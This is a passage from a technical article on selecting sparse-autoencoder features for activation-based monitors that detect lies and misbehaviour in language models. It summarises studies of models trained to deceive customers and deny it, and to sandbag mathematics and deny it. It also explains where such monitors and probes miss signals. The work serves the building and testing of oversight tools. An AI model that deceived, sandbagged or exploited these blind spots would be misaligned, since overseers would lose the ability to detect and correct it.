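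### Do single neurons mix concepts?

Mixed neurons would be another source of joint signals. Suppose 5% of answers are lies, 5% are poetry, and lies are as common in poetry as in other answers. A neuron that is active on every lie and all poetry has 0.189 bits of relevance. A poetry feature has none, but adding it removes most of the false alarms and provides another 0.083 bits. mRMR would score the poetry feature at −0.189, below a distractor, because it overlaps with the neuron.

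Work by Cammarata and by Shone and Dunlap in October and November 2026 suggests that such neurons are less common than researchers used to think. But Shone and Dunlap's figure of about 1% covers only concepts present at the same time, so a neuron could still respond to lies in one conversation and poetry in another. Tigges and colleagues did find some neurons with several roles.

Some signals depend on how two features relate, so they could lie in combinations even if every neuron had a single meaning. If one neuron represented what a model believes and another what it asserts, a monitor would still have to compare the two, unless another feature already did so.

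### When the stored feature is missing

A monitor can miss a stored combination by reading the wrong layer. In the version of Jayabahu's game where the model had to work out the bit, a developer who collected features from layer 16 would have had at most the separate inputs to the combination, so every method of selecting a single feature for the truth would have failed. The best layer also varies with the task. In RAGLens, hallucinations in summaries and answers to questions were detected best near the middle layers, while the choice of layer mattered little for text generated from data. Hollinsworth and colleagues read six layers spread between 30% and 90% of the model's depth, which reduces the risk of missing the right one.

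The SAE may also fail to give the combination a feature. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, give a mathematical reason. They model the activations during some behaviour as a fixed cue, such as a frequent word, plus a part that varies over many directions because the behaviour can take many forms. If the varying part has size b and covers n directions, a sparse code with penalty λ keeps on average at most this share of its squared size:

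√(2/π) × e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√n / (2b)

Suppose a cue and a varying part both have size 1, and the penalty is 0.4. If the varying part covers 100 directions, u is 2 and at most 5% of the varying part survives. The cue shrinks only from 1 to 0.8, so it keeps 64% of its squared size. The SAE therefore keeps most of the cue, the word that accompanies the behaviour, and drops most of the behaviour itself, even though its dictionary could represent both perfectly.

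Ma and colleagues simplify heavily, but their experiments support the same conclusion. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features whose activation differed most between reasoning and other text. Inserting a few associated words into text that contained no reasoning activated between 45% and 90% of these features. In further tests with counterexamples, none of the remaining features reliably tracked reasoning. The experiments studied reasoning rather than misbehaviour, but a relation such as "the answer contradicts what the model believes" can also take countless forms, and ranking by relevance would favour features that respond to any cue word that went with it.

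An SAE's activation function, which sets weak values to zero, can also discard part of a signal. Xiong and colleagues compared features before and after this step. With a small Llama model on the TofuEval benchmark, balanced accuracy was 69% with the earlier values and 56% with the later ones. Developers who can obtain the earlier values may therefore recover some of what the SAE's sparsity removes.

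Finally, the model may never compute the relation. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so, while behaving normally with free users. Their probe separated false denials from honest ones with an AUC of 0.997 for enterprise customers, but only 0.75 when free users asked about the same goal. For free users, it flagged only 2% of the denials at a 2% false-alarm rate. The researchers suggest the model's free-tier persona may in some sense believe it has no such goal. If so, the activations would contain no mismatch for any choice of features to detect.

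In some cases the developer can prompt the model to make the comparison. Another model had learned to underperform at mathematics on purpose and deny it, and the probe's AUC on its denials was 0.63. The AUC rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the hidden behaviour. Follow-up questions such as "Did you respond truthfully?" may work similarly, by prompting the model to compare its answer with the information it has stored. On the larger Qwen models, adding such a question made every type of probe better at detecting politically motivated falsehoods. The wording matters most for small models. On SHADE-Arena, changing the question moved a probe's AUC by up to 0.33 on a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters, but by no more than 0.06 on those with 9 billion or more.

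## Choosing a small set that keeps joint signals, and checking it

No single remedy repairs every failure of greedy selection. The table compares eight of them.

| Remedy | What it repairs | What it still misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| JMI instead of mRMR | Rejection of useful partners that overlap with S | Pairs with neither member in S; triples | Almost none |
| Starting from the best pair | Pairs whose members have no relevance alone | Triples | Scoring every pair in the pool |
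| Forward selection, then backward elimination | Features that later additions made redundant | Any feature the search never added | A few hundred extra scores |
| Elimination from a larger shortlist | Groups whose members all reached the shortlist | Any feature outside the shortlist | Thousands of fitted classifiers |
| Relief scores | Pairs; some triples in small pools | Larger groups | Grows with the square of the number of examples |
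| Classifier on all features, then pruning | Lost noise-cancelling features; lost pairs, if the classifier is nonlinear | Signals too weak to learn from the examples | Many labelled examples |
| Additive model with pair terms | Pairs that a linear monitor cannot use | Features missing from S | One more surface to fit and inspect per pair |
| Learned embedding | Loss of information spread over many features | Detail that the compression discards | The short list itself |

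### Changing the score or the starting point

Replacing mRMR with JMI is the easiest change. JMI keeps the assertion feature when S contains only the belief feature, but it doesn't help select a pair when S contains neither member.

For such pairs, the developer can score every pair in the pool and start from the best one. Ranking pairs by total information would often waste this effort. Two ordinary features that each match a balanced label in 90% of cases, with independent errors, give 0.742 bits together. Two coins whose exclusive-or matches the label in 90% of cases give only 0.531 bits, so the ordinary pair would win, although forward selection would have found it anyway. A better score is the excess over the separate relevances:

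excess = I(X₁, X₂; Y) − I(X₁; Y) − I(X₂; Y)

This excess equals synergy minus redundant information. It is −0.320 bits for the ordinary pair and 0.531 bits for the coins. The developer can add both features from each of the pairs with the highest excess to S and use JMI to choose the rest.

With millions of pairs, some will score well by chance, so the best ones need a second test on fresh data. Among 1,000 pairs retested on 1,000 new examples, the highest score from chance alone is typically about 0.012 bits, compared with 0.029 in the first round.

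Choosing the whole set at once, as Venkateswara and colleagues do, can also reward a pair for the information its members add to each other. But their fastest method is unsuitable for this, because it adds up what each feature contributes alongside every other feature in the pool and keeps the features with the largest totals. In a pool of 16,384, a feature with 0.001 bits of relevance could total about 16 bits by adding that much alongside nearly every partner, while a coin would total only 1 bit because it has one useful partner.

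### Removing features instead of adding them

Backward elimination, the kind of pruning Wollstadt and colleagues run after their forward search, scores each selected feature X by I(X; Y | S without X). It removes only one feature at a time, because two exact copies would each score zero and deleting both would lose their information. If both coins are in S, each scores high because the other is present, so both are kept.

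Elimination cannot restore a feature that the forward search never added, because it scores only the members of S. It should also wait until the forward search has finished. If S contains one coin without its partner, that coin scores zero and elimination deletes it, leaving nothing in S that could lead the search to the other coin.

Starting from a larger shortlist makes it more likely that features with a joint signal are evaluated together. Reducing 200 features to 20 requires fitting about 19,900 classifiers if the developer retrains one for every possible removal. Training a single probe on random subsets takes much less computation. Stańczak and colleagues report that their probes took minutes or seconds on one graphics card, while retraining for every subset took hours. But their main probe is linear, so it would not detect the joint signal in the two-coin example.

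Which features go on the shortlist matters more than how the developer eliminates them afterward. If the developer fills the shortlist by relevance, it can miss features that are informative only together, just as the first greedy step does. As with the RAGLens ranking, the two coins would almost never both make the shortlist, and no later step could recover them. A safer shortlist reserves some places for pairs with a high excess.

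### Nearest-neighbour scores

Relief, an older family of methods, compares examples instead of combinations of features. For each example, it finds the nearest example with the same label (the hit) and the nearest with a different label (the miss). A feature loses weight when its value differs between the example and the hit, and gains weight when it differs between the example and the miss.

The two coins show why this can detect synergy. Examples with different labels always differ in exactly one coin, so any given coin differs half the time. Examples with the same label differ in both coins or in neither. Over all examples these two cases are equally common, so each coin again differs half the time and gets no weight. But close neighbours differ in fewer features, so those with the same label are more likely to differ in neither coin than in both. If each difference makes an example 10%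 less likely to count as a neighbour, a coin differs in 50% of near misses but only 44.8% of near hits, so its weight rises.

The same calculation explains why Relief works poorly with larger groups. The gap between misses and hits falls from 5.2 percentage points to 0.3 for the parity of three coins, and to 0.01 for four.

In *Advancing Interaction-Sensitive Feature Selection*, Kazemi-Nia, Bandhey and colleagues (2026) observed this pattern on simulated genetic data. With 1,600 examples and 100 features, most Relief variants ranked the two features of an exclusive-or above all the distractors. Only some variants found three-way parity, and none reliably found groups of four or five features. On noisier pairs, ranking by mutual information did about as well as a random order.

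Large pools were harder. With 20,000 features, the best variant consistently placed both members of a noisy pair in the top 10%, still a shortlist of 2,000. With 100,000 features, no variant was reliable. The variants that did best on pairs also count distant examples with the sign reversed, which makes them poor at finding features that are informative on their own. In pools of 10,000 or more, they ranked such a feature no better than chance.

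Relief needs less computation than scoring every pair when there are fewer examples than features. But in the pools where Relief works well, scoring every pair takes only minutes, so it looks like the better choice for features that are either on or off. Relief is more attractive for continuous activations because it needs no bins.

### Models that learn the combinations

Fitting one classifier to all the features and pruning afterwards avoids the first greedy step, but a linear classifier would still give belief and assertion no weight. Standard decision trees choose each split greedily, so neither feature looks useful at the top of the tree. A neural network can learn the exclusive-or of the two, and shuffling either feature's values among the examples would then ruin the network's predictions and reveal that feature's importance. But the network is unlikely to learn the pair from 16,384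 inputs and a few dozen lies.

An additive model with selected pair terms needs less data and remains readable:

log-odds = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(zⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(zⱼ, zₖ)

The first sum is the same as in RAGLens. Each term in the second sum is a function of two features, which a person can view as a coloured grid. Twenty features form only 190 pairs, so the developer can try them all and keep those that improve predictions on held-out data. For belief and assertion, one grid with four cells is enough. Interactions have added little on average in tests on harmful prompts, so a few such terms may be enough.

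The simplest way to combine features is to require several to be active at once. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, prove that such a rule can isolate a concept that no single feature isolates. This is possible only if no other example lies inside the concept's convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all its examples. In their experiments, though, they choose features by individual F1 score, so like a relevance shortlist, they can miss features that are useful only in combination.

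Learned embeddings compress features instead of selecting among them. In *Scalable partial information decomposition for symptom networks via supervised embeddings*, Hourican, Dignum and colleagues (2026) studied mental health questionnaires. To measure one answer's synergy with all the others, they compressed the others into a single variable with a few categories, chosen to preserve information about the target. On simulated data, estimates from their best embedding had a correlation of 0.92 with the exact synergy, compared with 0.76 when JMI selected a few answers instead.

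JMI, CMIM and ReliefF were almost perfect with three sources, because they could keep both of the remaining answers. With five sources, the average error in synergy rose to about 0.017 bits for the selection methods and 0.0095 for the best embedding. The comparison gives the embedding an advantage, because it reads every answer while the selection methods keep only some. A monitor built on an embedding would also have to read every feature, so people could no longer inspect a short list. A test with five sources is also much smaller than one with 16,384 features.

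The study shows that synergy can vary greatly between sets of variables. It made up 6% to 9% of the information in a depression questionnaire, but was the dominant part for 45% of the source pairs in an empathy questionnaire. So a developer has reason to measure what a selection has lost rather than assume the loss is small.

### The log-loss gap

Checking a selected set for missing signals requires a reference, which a probe on all the activations can provide. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) developed a suitable comparison in *Conditional probing*. They train one probe on a baseline and another on the baseline plus the full activations, then compare their performance. If the measure is log loss, the difference estimates how much information the activations add that this type of probe can use.

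Including the baseline in the second probe matters because comparing separate probes can hide information that the activations add. When Hewitt and colleagues compared separate probes on the language model RoBERTa, information about parts of speech seemed to fade in the later layers. Most of that decline disappeared once both probes could also read the word's identity. The later layers had lost information that the word itself provides, but still held what the context adds. For a monitor, the baseline is S. SAE features are not linear functions of the activations, so a linear probe on the activations alone could do worse than one on S even when the activations contain a lot of information that S lacks.

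Four probes are enough to find where signal is lost: a linear and a nonlinear probe on S, and a linear and a nonlinear probe on S plus all activations. The table gives their ideal log losses, in bits, for the earlier belief and assertion example, whose label has 0.286 bits of entropy.

| Situation | S, linear | S, nonlinear | S and activations, linear | S and activations, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
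| S has belief but not assertion | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0 |
| S has both | 0.286 | 0 | 0.286 | 0 |
| S has belief only, and the model also stores the mismatch | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the selection has lost everything useful, but a gap appears only between the nonlinear probes. In the second row, the selection is good and the monitor needs a different final classifier. In the third, a single feature is missing, and ordinary forward selection should be able to find it. A missing noise-cancelling feature would also appear as a gap between the linear probes.

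Real results will be less clear. A fifth probe that fits a separate curve to each feature, with no pair terms, would distinguish interactions between features from curved responses to single features.

The gap is an estimate, not a bound. A probe's held-out log loss cannot, on average, be lower than the true remaining uncertainty, so each loss is an upper bound. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) points out that the difference between two upper bounds need not bound the true difference. Suppose the true uncertainty is 0.40 bits given S and 0.20 bits given all activations, so the selection misses 0.20 bits. If the probe on S reaches 0.40 but the larger probe overfits and has a loss of 0.45, the measured gap is −0.05. If the probe on S trains badly and has a loss of 0.55 while the larger one reaches 0.22, the measured gap is 0.33.

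The developer can reduce these errors by tuning each probe on validation data and comparing the losses example by example. But when there are few confirmed lies, even a well-tuned nonlinear probe may fail to learn a real interaction, so a small gap between the losses is weak evidence that nothing is missing.

### Planting signals

A developer can test the selection procedure directly by planting artificial signals in the pool, because the developer knows which features it should select. To make a synergistic pair, the developer sets feature a by a fair coin toss for each example, sets feature b to the exclusive-or of a and the label, and then flips b in a random 30% of examples. Neither feature alone gives any information about the label, however rare the label is, but together they give 0.119 bits about a balanced label.

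Changing the share of flips changes how hard the pair is to find. With no flips the pair gives the full bit, and with 45% it gives only 0.007 bits. Running the procedure with several shares of flips shows the weakest pair it can find with the available data. Without this test, a report that a search found no joint signals is hard to interpret.

To create a noise-cancelling feature, the developer can take an informative feature X, generate random noise D with the same variance as X, replace X in the pool with X + D, and add D as a separate feature. Recovering X then requires both features. Near-copies of X in the pool could make D unnecessary, so the developer should remove them first.

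The planted features must enter the pool before any filter or shortlist, since that step is often the one that would remove them. Plain ranking and mRMR should fail both tests, although mRMR may select the coins through tie-breaking if the label is balanced. JMI should keep D if it has selected X + D early, but will find the coins only if one of them happens to enter S. Starting from pairs with a high excess should keep both signals. A procedure that keeps D but loses the coins may still be good enough for a monitor that ends in a linear probe.

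It also helps to add copies of real features with their values shuffled among the examples. The shuffled copies have realistic distributions but no link to the label, so the number that enter S indicates how many real features were selected by chance.

A single run with a planted pair is weak evidence that a procedure keeps such pairs reliably. Even if it keeps the pair in 20 runs out of 20, its true success rate could be as low as about 86%. Real joint signals may also be sparser or less regular than planted ones, so passing the test shows only that the procedure can find signals like the planted ones.

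### Resampling and detection rates

The next check is to repeat the selection on resampled data. Each run should draw whole conversations, because tokens from the same conversation resemble one another. It should also repeat every step, including the shortlist. Features that appear in most runs are less likely to have been selected by chance. Low overlap between runs is not always a problem, since different runs may select different members of a pair of near-copies. For joint signals, the developer should count how often both members of a pair appear in the same run, because either one alone may be useless.

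Resampling does not reveal features that respond to a quirk of the whole dataset. To find them, the developer can leave out all examples of one kind of misbehaviour, such as sabotage, select features using the other kinds, and test them on the one left out. Testing on different data can reveal a large drop in performance, as it did for the RAGLens detector whose AUC fell to 0.53 on another benchmark.

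The final measure should be the detection rate at a fixed, low false-alarm rate, because mutual information averages over all cases, including many that a monitor would never flag. Of the two features from Naghibi and colleagues described earlier, one detects all lies with 20% false alarms and the other detects half of them with none. In a balanced sample, mutual information is higher for the first, and so is AUC (0.90 versus 0.75). But if the developer can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of honest answers, a monitor using the first feature has to ignore 95% of its activations and catches 5% of lies, while one using the second still catches 50%.

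Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes many honest examples. At a rate of 0.1%, 1,000 honest answers produce about one false alarm, while 100,000 produce about 100, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 10%. Lies are usually scarcer. With 50 lies, a detection rate of 80% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so small differences between selected sets are weak evidence that one is better.

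### Features that change when the SAE is retrained

A stable selection from one SAE may still depend on that SAE. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features had a close match in the other SAE. Many of the unmatched features were interpretable, so any one SAE is likely to lack some features that a monitor could use.

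Smaller dictionaries are more stable. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on GPT-2, a small older model. Under a looser definition of a match, the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, though most features reappeared in almost all of them or almost none. The unstable features contributed little to reconstructing the activations and often responded to fragments of words or punctuation.

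A developer could therefore prioritise features that reappear, but discarding all the others is risky. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and signs of misbehaviour may also be rare. A feature that has little effect on reconstruction can still be informative about lies.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features, taken together, cover much the same directions in every run. The SAEs seem to divide a shared space differently, so whether a signal is joint may depend on the training run. One SAE might have separate features for a noisy deception signal and its disturbance, while another has a single feature close to their difference. The developer should repeat the selection on a second SAE and compare detection rates, rather than expect the same features to appear.

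This check is needed even when reconstruction is good. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on a Gemma model, training on 5 million tokens gave nearly the same reconstruction quality, but only 2% of the features closely matched those from the larger run. Training on 50 million tokens raised the share to 29%.

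Even a feature with a clear meaning can miss new cases. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new texts resembling those that activate a given feature, then checked whether the feature was active on them. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Human judges found most of the missed texts indistinguishable from the originals. Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs grew wider. A developer can apply the same test to each selected feature by rewording known cases of misbehaviour.

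Neurons avoid the first of these problems because they are part of the model and do not depend on a separate training run. If a monitor uses SAE features, the developer should store the exact SAE with the monitor and treat any retrained SAE as a new pool of features that requires a new selection and new tests.
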